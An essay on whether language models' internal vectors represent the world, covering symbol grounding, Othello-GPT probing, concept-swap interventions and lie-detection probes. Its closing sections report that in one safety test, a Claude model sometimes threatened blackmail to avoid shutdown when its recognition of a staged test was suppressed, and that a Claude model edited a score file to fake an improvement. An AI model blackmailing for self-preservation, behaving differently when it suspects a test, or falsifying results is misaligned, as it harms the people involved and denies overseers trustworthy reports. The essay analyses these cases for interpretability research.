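The word "cat" is the easiest candidate to rule out. If the vector is also active on French text about a "chat", and on a description of a purring pet that never names the animal, it is not about the English word. The other candidates are harder to separate because they usually coincide. Milk is an exception. Stories often mention cats and milk together, and many people believe milk is good for cats, but it upsets many adult cats' stomachs. If a model answers "yes" when asked whether milk is good for cats, its answer is wrong about cats but matches what many people believe.

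The vector could be about cats even if the model's answer is wrong. Nora might also believe that milk is good for cats, and her belief would be false but still about cats. So we cannot choose between the candidates by counting true answers. We need to know what makes an answer an error, which is the disjunction problem in a new setting.

### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more characters, never to the things they stand for. He used the example to illustrate the *symbol grounding problem*, which is how symbols in a machine could have a meaning that does not depend on the people who interpret them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that a similar problem arises for networks that compute with vectors. The vectors for "cat"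 and "kitten" are close together because the words occur in similar contexts, but this seems to connect text only with more text.

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a well-known version of the worry, which Williams retells. Two English speakers on separate desert islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that is extremely good at finding statistical patterns listens in, then cuts the cable and answers one speaker in the other's place. Its replies about coconuts are plausible, but it has never encountered a coconut and cannot connect the signals with one. Bender and Koller conclude that a system with access only to the form of language cannot learn meaning.

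Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people mean by "grounding", which Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, summarises:

- *referential* grounding connects a representation with the thing it is about;
- *sensorimotor* grounding connects it with perception and movement;
- *relational* grounding connects words with other words;
- *communicative* grounding coordinates what two speakers understand;
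- *epistemic* grounding connects words with stored knowledge.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think the vector grounding problem is about referential grounding, and they deliberately leave open whether language models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. It would at least provide a standard for judging when a representation is in error. A frog's visual state may misrepresent a piece of card as food even if the frog understands nothing, and a model's answer about milk could be mistaken in the same way.

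### Functions acquired in training

According to Rhee, the 2026 version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper sets two conditions for referential grounding. A state must have a suitable causal and informational relation to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying information about that thing. Neither condition requires the system to perceive the thing directly. The cat vector plausibly meets the first, since people see cats and write about them, and their writing shapes the model's weights. Whether it meets the second depends on how engineers trained the model.

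The first stage, *pre-training*, compares the model's prediction with the token that actually comes next and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. It treats a common falsehood the same way as a common truth. Williams therefore argues that pre-training gives a model the task of producing probable text. He imagines Poland moving its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, with hardly anyone hearing about it for a while. During that time, "Warsaw" would still be the right prediction of what people will write, although it would be the wrong answer to a question about Poland's capital.

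Many models then go through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of responses, and may look for honesty and helpfulness when they do. Engineers use these preferences to train a second network that scores the model's responses, and the scores guide further changes to the model's weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, as does Williams, that this training can give a model functions that concern the world, because an answer's accuracy now helps to determine whether training preserves the tendency to give it.

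One difficulty is that people reward what they *believe* to be accurate. If they all think milk is good for cats, their feedback will reinforce the mistake, which suggests that the model's task is to match their beliefs. But Nora also learned about cats from adults who corrected her according to their own beliefs, and her thoughts are not about those adults. A functional theorist can say that the corrections were useful because the adults were mostly right about cats, and can say the same about models as long as the people giving feedback are mostly right.

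Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, thinks that such training controls a model's outputs without significantly changing its internal representations, and points out that earlier models had similar abilities without it. But Dretske's learner came to represent cows without any change in the brain pattern, because success changed what the pattern led to. Feedback might likewise make the cat vector represent cats by changing what the vector leads to.

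Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow that pre-training alone may be enough in limited domains. This is plausible if tracking the world helps a model predict text. For example, keeping track of the pieces is a good way to predict the next move in the record of a board game. A state could then have the function of tracking a piece because tracking it improved the model's predictions.

### Structural correspondence with the world

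Williams asks whether language models might represent the world as maps do. Researchers have found many structural matches between models and the world. In an early language model, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen". Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared models' vectors for colour words with a standard map of how people perceive colours, and found a modest but statistically significant match. Gurnee and Tegmark used probes to read the locations of landmarks and the dates of events from models' activations.

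People use the words "turquoise" and "teal" in similar sentences partly because the colours are similar, so the statistics of text have some of the same structure as the colours. These models may therefore represent colours, places and dates, or they may be relying only on the text. Williams's two conditions help to distinguish these possibilities. They require that a system's processing be sensitive to the internal structure and that the match explain the system's success.

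There is some evidence for sensitivity. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that when a model named the capital of Poland, certain layers added a vector that changed the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added this vector while the model was processing other countries, it tended to change "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so the vector is at best part of the mechanism.

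Williams suggests finding out which match explains success by using cases where the world and the text differ. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Researchers could shift a model's activations towards the real pattern of countries and capitals, or towards the pattern of words that occur together, and see which change improves its performance more. For a model that has only been pre-trained, better performance means better predictions of text, but the model could still use real geography to make those predictions. When continuing a passage by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the correct capital and then alter it.

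Chen and colleagues (2023) ran part of such a test. They used a probe to estimate what a model's activations should be for a city's true latitude and longitude, then moved the activations towards or away from those values. Moving them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while moving them closer helped only slightly. Williams points out that Chen and colleagues measured success by true answers, although the models had learned only to predict text. He also points out that they did not test the rival pattern of words. The results show that activations associated with location affect the answers, but they do not yet show that the activations' match with real places explains the models' success.

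### Inferential role

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply to Bender and Koller with a version of the view that a state's meaning is its role. On their account, the cat vector could mean *cat* because of its relations to other internal states, such as those associated with "animal", "whiskers" and "feathers", even if the model had no contact with cats.

This is most plausible for logical words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, describe the usual account, on which someone means *and* by a word if they are disposed to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of A and B from "A and B". If a model's outputs follow the same rules, perhaps it also means *and*. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the rules are only templates until A and B stand for something true or false. An electrical switch can have the same structure,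 with high and low voltage in place of true and false. So the account seems to need contents it has not yet explained.

A defender can reply that all the roles fix all the contents together, but I still find it hard to see how relations inside the model could distinguish water from the similar liquid on Twin Earth. Rules for responding to the environment helped Sellars with this problem, but a text-only model has no direct counterpart to them. Its internal relations might narrow down what the cat vector could be about without connecting it to any particular animals.

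### Words with a history

A person can talk about things they have never encountered by using words that others have already connected with them. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this idea to language models, using an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt. Lucy, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In fact, Kurt Gödel proved it. When Lucy repeats the claim to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, even though she knows nothing true about him that distinguishes him from anyone else. She can refer to him because the name came to her with a history of use. The words in a model's training text have such a history too, so they already refer to things.

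This is a good reply to the octopus argument when applied to words. But the words in a book about cats also have a history, and the book has no internal state that represents cats. So even if the word "cat" in a model's output refers to cats, it does not follow that the model's cat vector does.

Rhee thinks reference is more like a *profile* than a link between one word and one thing. A profile is a pattern of descriptions, distinctions, corrections and inferences through which people come to talk about the same thing. This pattern leaves traces in text, and training turns them into relations among a language model's weights and activations that affect what it writes. For example, these relations help the model distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative form of reference, though not the human kind.

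On this account, the content of a model's states would depend on people, but unlike the content of Nora's label, it would not depend on how people read it. The history connecting a vector with cats would be the same even if nobody ever read the model's output.

### The argument that outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model's outputs have even borrowed meaning. Their argument has two premises:

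1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever or whatever produces them has suitable intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models do not have these attitudes.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in the window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and assumes she means the baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that she has said something false, which suggests that her intention, not her listeners' interpretation, fixes the meaning. They extend the point to all words, because any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages. The intentions need not be explicit, and a child can have them without having the concept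 of meaning.

They give several reasons for the second premise. Tokens are often fragments that mean nothing alone. A model has a single vector for "bat", whether the text is about the animal or the sports equipment. The same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, so nothing in the network itself shows that its numbers encode words. And since training teaches a model to predict tokens, any intentions it had would be about tokens.

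The claim about "bat" is true only when the word enters the network. As Schüle explains, the usual language models compare each word with its context, so "play" gets one vector in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play". Later layers can therefore distinguish the two kinds of bat. The point about proteins also seems to prove too much, since nerve impulses from the ear are much like those from the eye, but we don't conclude that the brain cannot represent sounds. The claim about prediction is more serious, but it depends on whether training can give a model functions that concern more than text.

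The first premise is doubtful too. In reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a speaker can borrow a name's reference only if they intend to use the name as others do. They cite Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, and so is no longer using it for the emperor. The example shows that a contrary intention can break the name's connection to the emperor, but not that a speaker without such an intention needs a further one to preserve the connection.

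People learn a lot from the outputs of language models, which may seem surprising if the outputs are meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare the outputs to an ant's trail that happens to spell out a sentence in the sand. A reader can interpret the sentence by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result *ersatz* meaning. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because the ant's sentence is a coincidence. If a model reliably writes true sentences about bats, there must be an explanation, and it presumably includes people who knew about bats.

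Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a model to a photocopier instead. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful even though the machine intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this because the copy preserves Carson's text, but they deny that a model preserves meaning in the same way. They imagine people who write the same sentences we do, in the same patterns, but mean something quite different by them. Training on their text would produce the same weights and outputs as training on ours.

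But a photocopier would also produce the same marks from either community's books, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meaning. The example of the two communities shows that a model's weights alone do not determine meaning. Externalists already believe the same about brains because of cases like Twin Earth. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still reply that a model, unlike a photocopier, writes new sentences.

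Their conclusion is also about outputs, not internal states. A frog's visual state can represent a fly without a communicative intention. So someone could accept that a model's sentences are meaningless and still hold that its cat vector is about cats.

### Content that people have already grounded

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models get round the grounding problem rather than solve it. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects and the arrows between them. Here the objects are sets, such as human-written texts, trained models and propositions about the world, and the arrows are relations between them.

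There are two routes from a person's question to an answer. On the human route, someone consults reliable text and interprets it. On the model's route, someone writes a prompt, the model produces an output, and a person interprets that. If *h* is the questioner's situation, the model's answer is sound when

P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*).

A model's answer is sound if every proposition a reader gets from it is one that a well-informed person could have got from reliable text. Suppose Alice asks what photosynthesis needs, and such a person would list light, carbon dioxide and water. The answer "light and carbon dioxide" is sound but incomplete, while "light, carbon dioxide and soil" is unsound because soil is not on that list.

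The argument about grounding can be put as follows:

1. To ground its symbols, a system needs its own contact with the world through perception and action, and must take part in the practice of giving reasons.
2. A language model works only on text that people have already grounded, and people supply the interpretation of what it produces.
3. So a model's apparent grasp of meaning belongs to the people who wrote the text and those who read the output.

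According to Floridi and colleagues, a model learns that people *say* Paris is the capital of France, not that it is. They would reject Piantadosi and Hill's proposal because human concepts get their roles partly from perception and social practice. They also reject Coelho Mollo and Millière's proposal, arguing that even if an internal state tracks something in the world, it does so only because the people who wrote the training text tracked it first.

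The mathematics does not establish the first premise. The formula measures whether two sets of answers agree, and it would apply equally to a person who had learned everything from books. The diagram has an arrow for people's experience of the world but none for the model's. We could add an arrow for people writing about the cats they see, which would create a path from cats to the trained model. The disagreement is about whether this indirect path is enough.

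Floridi and colleagues accept that a person can learn about Paris from documents. They could reply that the person also has direct contact with other things, while a text-only model has no direct contact with anything. This difference is real, since Harnad's dictionary would be much more useful to someone who already knew what a few of the characters stood for. But the people who wrote the model's text had direct contact with many things, so Floridi and colleagues would still need to argue that the model itself must have such contact.

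### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported that the internal structures of models become more alike as the models grow larger and more capable, even when some learn from text and others from images. Their *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* holds that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If a language model's internal structure came only from quirks of text, we might expect a model trained on pictures to have a different one.

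Models are difficult to compare directly because their units do not correspond. So researchers give the models matching inputs, such as photographs and their captions, and compare how each model relates the inputs to each other. One measure finds each input's *k* nearest neighbours in both models and calculates the fraction that the two models share. If a cat's three nearest neighbours are a dog, a fox and a rabbit in one model and a dog, a fox and a cushion in the other, the overlap is two thirds. Other measures, called *global*, compare the similarities among all the inputs at once.

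Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that a model's size can inflate these scores in two ways. The first is through width, the number of units in a layer. Many global measures give a positive score even to unrelated vectors, and this score increases with the ratio of units to inputs. Neighbour overlap is much less affected. With *n* inputs and *k* neighbours counted for each, the overlap expected by chance is *k*/(*n* − 1), so ten neighbours among 1,001 inputs give 1 per cent however wide the models are.

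The second involves depth, the number of layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers give 2,304, and the highest score that arises by chance tends to increase with the number of comparisons.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs many times, so that a photograph of a cat might go with a caption about a bridge. They counted a real score only if it exceeded a threshold set by the shuffled scores. When the real score was the highest across layers, they also took the highest score across layers from each shuffle. The convergence in global measures then largely disappeared. Neighbour overlap between image and text models remained significant, but agreement in local distances did not. Both kinds of model tend to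 place a fox among a cat's nearest neighbours, but not at matching distances. Gröger and colleagues call their more modest conclusion the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arrange criteria for agreement in a mathematical ordering called a lattice. The Platonic hypothesis is that agreement holds at the top of this ordering, but the evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, which is near the bottom. The evidence could therefore be sound without supporting the full hypothesis.

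Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that even strong agreement between models would not settle what they represent, because it leaves the disjunction problem unsolved. A model's states vary with many things. Measures of similarity can show that two models organise their inputs alike, but not which of those things their states are about. For example, the mercury in two identical tubes will rise and fall together whether people use the tubes to measure temperature or pressure.

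A defender of the Platonic hypothesis can reply that the world best explains the agreement. A model trained only on images and one trained only on text may both place cats near foxes because cats are like foxes. Such agreement counts against the idea that the text model's structure reflects only quirks of language. But people choose what to photograph and write about, so their shared interests may explain part of the agreement. And even if cats are the ultimate cause of the structure, a state need not be about its cause.

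Landau and Keren, drawing on Shea, recommend finding out which states a model uses, how they contribute to success and failure at particular tasks, and what functions training has given them.

### Images, tools and action

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that learning from images, or having a body, is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. Images might not be enough because some models learn from them by predicting which caption belongs to which picture. A camera provides a more direct connection with cats than text does, but this training rewards matching pictures to what people write about them, and the model's states may have acquired only the function of making those matches.

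Images can nevertheless affect how a model uses a word. Floridi and colleagues describe experiments in which Wu and colleagues (2025) kept information about a scene separate from the text of a conversation. A matching scene made the right word more predictable than word statistics alone would explain. When Wu and colleagues disabled some of the components that carried information from the scene to the prediction, the predictions got worse.

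Floridi and colleagues do not count this as grounding. They argue that a picture is another representation made by people, so learning to connect it with a word only connects two representations. They say the same about web search results and even a robot's sensor data, which they contrast with the "experiential" contact that people have with the world. But a camera left running in a kitchen will record a cat whether or not anyone wants it to, and Nora's brain also receives only signals from her eyes. If experience makes her signals different, grounding requires consciousness, and the important contrast is no longer between text and images. A functional theorist has no reason to accept that requirement.

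Action may matter more than images because it changes what training can reward. Williams mentions SayCan, a robot controlled partly by a language model. If someone spills a drink, it can plan the steps, find a sponge and wipe up the spill. Whether it succeeds depends on the sponge, not on what people usually write about sponges. Bickhard would add that such a robot can expect one result and get another, though a system that can act does not necessarily learn from the outcome.

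Suppose engineers trained a robot to feed cats and gave it feedback based on whether the cats stayed healthy. Training would favour states that tracked what cats can digest over states that tracked what people say about cats and milk. A text-only model could get this feedback only through people, such as owners who noticed their cats were ill and wrote about it.

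## Whether content explains what a network does

Feedback about the health of cats might help to fix what a robot's internal state is about, but it would not show whether the robot pours water and not milk *because* the state is about cats. O'Brien's three claims raise this question for any network:

1. A network's internal states cause its outputs in virtue of their content.
2. The network's intrinsic properties do not determine the content of its states.
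3. The network produces its outputs in virtue of its intrinsic properties.

People who say that a model answered "Paris" because it represents France assume that content causes outputs. But most theories of grounding imply that content depends on something outside the network. The claim about intrinsic properties is easier to check for a network than for a brain, because anyone can work from a copy of the network. Given the weights and the tokens of a prompt, a person could in principle calculate every activation and the probability of every possible next token without knowing that the prompt was about France. The weights and the prompt may fix only these probabilities, since software usually uses them to pick the next token at random.

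The calculation shows that the numbers are enough to produce the output, but other properties could still be relevant. Kim's argument would also count against activations as causes, since they are higher-level properties that a chip realizes with voltages. The worry specific to content, for networks as for brains, is that it may depend on things outside the system.

Content might still be useful. Knowing what a state stands for could let us predict outputs without doing the network's arithmetic. It could also help explain why training produced this network, or why its answers are correct.

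### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A player must place a disc so that an unbroken line of one or more of the opponent's discs lies between it and another of the player's own. The player then flips those discs to their own colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on records of Othello games. Each record listed squares, such as E3 and D6, in the order of play. The training data did not include the rules or any description of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top-ranked next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. It had not simply memorised games. When the researchers trained it without any games that opened with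 C5, about a quarter of all possible games, the error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

The legal moves depend on where the discs are, so the network might keep track of the board. Li and colleagues trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified more than 20 per cent of squares, only slightly fewer than on an untrained network. Non-linear probes misclassified as few as 1.7 per cent, compared with at least 25 per cent on an untrained network.

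The researchers then tested whether the network used this information.

1. They gave the network part of a game and chose one square, such as E6, where there was a white disc.
2. They adjusted the activations until the probe reported a black disc there.
3. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because later layers partly restored the original colour.
4. They compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. If there were ten legal moves, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal ones it included and the legal ones it left out.

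Over 1,000 cases, the adjustment reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the altered board, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have stored what usually follows those positions, because they never occurred in its training. This is good evidence that it works out legal moves from an internal record of the board.

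Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler code in the same network. Linear probes could read the board with up to 99.6 per cent accuracy when discs were labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, compared with about 75 per cent when they were labelled black or white. The researchers could change a disc's represented owner just by adding a direction to the activations. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the more complicated method did.

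The discovery suggests that the state is about who owns each disc rather than its colour. If a black disc stays on E6, its colour remains the same, but it belongs to the player about to move only on every other move. Non-linear probes for colour were also very accurate, so accuracy alone could not show which description was better. The simpler code is evidence for ownership, as is the fact that some parts of the network attend only to every other move. The researchers revised their view of the vehicle and its content together, as Mace and Roskies say neuroscientists do.

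The network's representation of the board does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. As the board fills up, a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves, so the network may be using a shortcut. But altering the represented board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with an average of only 0.112 errors. Nanda and colleagues suggest that several mechanisms are at work. If so, "it predicts D6 because it represents the board" may fully explain a prediction early in a game but only partly explain one later.

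The result holds for more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA and Mistral. They report that the models learned similar features of the board, and that these features could be matched to the real layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy without labelled examples.

### Swapping concepts inside a language model

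Researchers have since run similar experiments on much larger models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, finds a direction in the activations for each token in a model's vocabulary. Roughly, the direction for "spider" is the one in which a small push makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand prompts, to write "spider" now or later.

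To replace "spider" with "ant", let *h* be the activations at one point in the text, and let *V* be a matrix whose two columns are the vectors for "spider" and "ant". The researchers calculate *c* = *V*⁺*h*, where *V*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *V*. This gives two numbers, which measure how much of each vector *h* contains. They exchange the numbers to get σ(*c*), and then set

*h*_new = *h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*).

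Suppose *h* contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant". The swap subtracts 4 units of "spider", adds 4 of "ant", and leaves the part of *h* at right angles to both vectors unchanged.

One prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model answers "8", though neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word "spider". Swapping the model's vector for "spider" with the vector for another concept changes the answer to "6". On 50 prompts that required an unstated step like this, a swap produced the expected new answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had worked out the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the vector for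 "spider" worked only because it already contained some of the vector for "8".

A single swap could also change several kinds of answer. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. But such swaps were unreliable. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, they produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was made at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worked badly, perhaps because the model handles small numbers differently or because the lens found the wrong vectors for them.

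In another experiment, researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped its internal representation of "Spanish" for that of "French". The model then said that a passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in the same language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Presumably more than one vehicle carries information about the language, and the swap changed only one. Some of the processing after the swap fitted a French passage and some a Spanish one, so it would be misleading to say simply that the model represented the passage as French.

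Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, considers whether these patterns might be like a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Changing a pattern changed the answer, so the experiments show that the patterns are causes. But the soprano's plea also caused the glass to break, and its meaning made no difference. All these interventions change a vehicle. Researchers cannot test whether the answer changes when they change only what a vector is about, keeping the vector and the rest of the network the same. However, we can compare two networks that are alike inside and differ only in their surroundings and history.

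### Two games and one network

Feud is a card game invented here as an example. It has no board and uses 64 cards, each with a code from A1 to H8. One player's cards in play are face up and the other's are face down. The rule book lists chains of cards, which happen to match the rows, columns and diagonals of an Othello board. A player who claims a card turns over any of the opponent's cards that lie between that card and another of the player's own in a chain. If the starting positions also match, every legal game of Feud has the same record as some legal game of Othello.

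Engineers could train one network on records of Othello and another on records of Feud. By coincidence, the two sets of records might contain the same lists of codes in the same order. If the networks also started with the same weights and the computers performed the training calculations identically, the networks would end up with the same weights. We would read the same state as "the disc on E6 belongs to the player about to move" in the Othello network and as "card E6 belongs to the player about to move" in the Feud network. Li and colleagues' intervention would produce the same number of errors in both.

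No experiment on the inside of these networks could show that it matters whether their states are about discs or cards. The case resembles Twin Earth but is much less far-fetched, since engineers copy networks all the time.

Causal and functional theorists can say that the two networks' contents differ, at least if people played the games. Discs led people to write the Othello records, cards led them to write the Feud records, and training made each network good at predicting moves in one of the games. This is less clear for the real Othello-GPT, because a program generated its 20 million random games and could have done so even if no discs had ever existed. A functional theorist might say that it tracks an abstract game, but Feud may be the same abstract game with different equipment.

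The two networks are harder to tell apart on structural theories. The internal pattern matches the discs and the cards equally well, and O'Brien's appeal to dispositions does not help, because each network is disposed only to output codes such as E6. The networks also have the same content on a theory based on internal inferential role. Egan would say that they compute the same function and we gloss it differently for people interested in different games. Dennett could treat both interpretations as equally good. Bickhard would presumably deny that either network has content, because neither acts and finds out what happens.

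This makes it hard to defend the claim that content causes outputs. If the contents differ between the games, the difference has no effect on any output. If they are the same, content may well have effects, but it must be something both games share, such as "item E6 belongs to the side about to move", which is not about discs.

A defender of wide content can reply by appealing to how the networks came to be as they are. Suppose Othello players had stopped counting diagonal lines before anyone collected the records. The Othello network would then have learned different weights, and the Feud network would not. The rules for discs are therefore a structuring cause, in Dretske's sense, and help to explain why the Othello network is wired to predict D6 in a certain position. But if engineers moved the Feud network to an Othello website, it would predict legal moves there just as well from the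 first game, although discs had played no part in its training.

### Where content and text statistics come apart

The records of Othello and Feud never differ, so no test on records can distinguish discs from cards. Researchers can, however, look for cases in which the usual patterns of text about a subject do not match the subject itself. Wu (2026) proposes such a test in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*.

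Wu's main argument is that existing theories of mind cannot explain how a system first comes to represent anything, because they start with systems that already do. In discussing language models, Wu distinguishes *statistical encodings*, which compress regularities in data, from *content-manipulable representations*, which a system uses according to what they are about and which can be wrong in a way that the system's own organisation detects. If a system has such representations, we would expect its operations to follow their content even when text statistics favour a different result.

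For example, we could tell a language model that diagonal lines do not count in a new version of Othello, and ask it for a legal move. Some moves that are common in records of ordinary games would be illegal. The model would sometimes choose these moves if it relied on those records, but not if it kept track of the new game.

Wu cites several studies as evidence. According to Wu:

- Wan and colleagues (2024) found that models' logical reasoning was sensitive to wording and order;
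- Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that performance fell when problems no longer matched common-sense associations, although their logical structure was the same;
- Bubeck and colleagues (2023), who explored GPT-4, found strong performance where familiar patterns suggested the right answer, and fragile performance where they did not.

Wu also appeals to Judea Pearl's argument that observational statistics alone do not determine what causes what. This argument is less decisive for language models than it may seem, because text includes reports of experiments, in which people changed one thing and wrote down what happened. Wu concludes that the evidence is consistent with the view that models have only statistical encodings, but does not claim that it proves this.

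The studies also tested older models, from 2023 and early 2024, and models in 2026 may not fail in the same way. The experiments on newer Claude models make a purely superficial account less plausible. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for example, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. But Gurnee and colleagues were not trying to separate content from text statistics. Most texts correctly say that spiders have eight legs and ants have six, so these examples cannot distinguish the two. Their results therefore do not settle how current models would do on Wu's test, and finding out would require running it on those models.

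Othello-GPT passes a small version of the test, because its predictions followed the rules even on the boards that no legal game could reach. Wu could correctly reply that the rules are themselves a regularity in the records, which the network has compressed. But if a network that applies the rules correctly in positions unlike any in its training still has only a statistical encoding, it is hard to see what behaviour could show that it had more.

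Failing the test would not be conclusive either. People also make more mistakes in logic when a valid conclusion sounds false, and we do not infer from this that their thoughts are about nothing. The test can therefore provide evidence, but not proof, that a network tracks more than which words usually occur together.

### Claims that a model believes, knows or lies

Researchers who report experiments like these often say that a model knows or believes something. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that it is important to interpret AI systems in terms of *propositional attitudes*, because this is the central way we understand people. A propositional attitude is a state such as a belief, a desire or a degree of confidence, together with the proposition it concerns. Chalmers proposes the goal of *thought logging*, which means building a system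 that records all of an AI's relevant attitudes over time. A log of Nora's attitudes at noon might include a belief that there is water in the glass and a desire to drink it.

The Jacobian lens gives much less than this. It produces a list of words, and a word such as "spider" is not a proposition. Williams and colleagues take up Chalmers's point that talk of "features" hides the difference between representing a thing or property and representing a whole fact. Representing a proposition is not enough for belief either, since believing that a house is on fire is very different from intending to set it on fire. Othello-GPT comes closer to having something like beliefs. Its state for E6 connects that square with an owner, and the network uses the state much as a player uses a belief about the board. But nothing in the experiments suggests that the network wants to win, and one version was trained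 on random games, which don't favor good moves.

The words used to label a network's internal patterns can still be useful evidence. Anthropic describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model did not threaten blackmail, but the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it had written anything. When researchers turned off these and related patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Anthropic concludes that the model had noticed the situation was staged.

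The intervention shows that the patterns affected the behaviour, but not whether the model believed the emails were fake, treated this as a possibility, or was in a state that usually accompanies fiction. Which of these is true may not matter much for safety testing. If the patterns are active in tests and inactive in real use, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. That conclusion requires a correlation and a causal effect, but no theory of content.

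An accusation of lying requires more than a false statement, since jokes, fiction and honest mistakes can all involve false statements without being lies. Williams and colleagues give the standard definitions, on which deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief, and lying means asserting something one does not believe. We could define AI deception more loosely, as output that predictably misleads people, but then we would not need to look inside the model to find it.

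Much of the research on detecting lies therefore looks for beliefs. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell used probes to read from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann objected that the existing probes did not generalise well, and that a state is not a belief unless the system uses it in an appropriate way. Marks and Tegmark responded with new sets of statements and with interventions. Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed criteria for belief that a state can meet to varying degrees. This seems sensible, because a state may guide some of a model's answers but not others, as the Spanish passages showed.

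But these improvements do not remove the problem about content. Suppose a model answers that milk is good for cats, while a reliable probe classifies the statement as false. If the internal state is about cats, the answer conflicts with what the model represents, and could be a lie if the model also intended to mislead. If the state is about what experts write, the model represents that experts would disagree, and may represent nothing about cats that its answer could contradict. The activations, the answer and the results of every intervention could be the same in both cases. To call the answer a lie, we would need a reason to prefer one account of the content, as well as evidence of an intention to mislead.

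Ordinary language makes this easy to overlook. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that even a verb such as "says" can suggest an intentional speaker, and they recommend describing AI systems one capacity at a time. In the milk example, the experiment found that a certain state varies with whether statements are true, and that changing this state changes the model's answers. A researcher could report that instead of saying that the model knows it is lying.

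Developers often have enough to act on without the stronger claim. In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. The pattern for "manipulation" was active as it wrote the false values. Whether that pattern was about manipulation or only about the word, the scores were false and the developers had a reason to look for it elsewhere.
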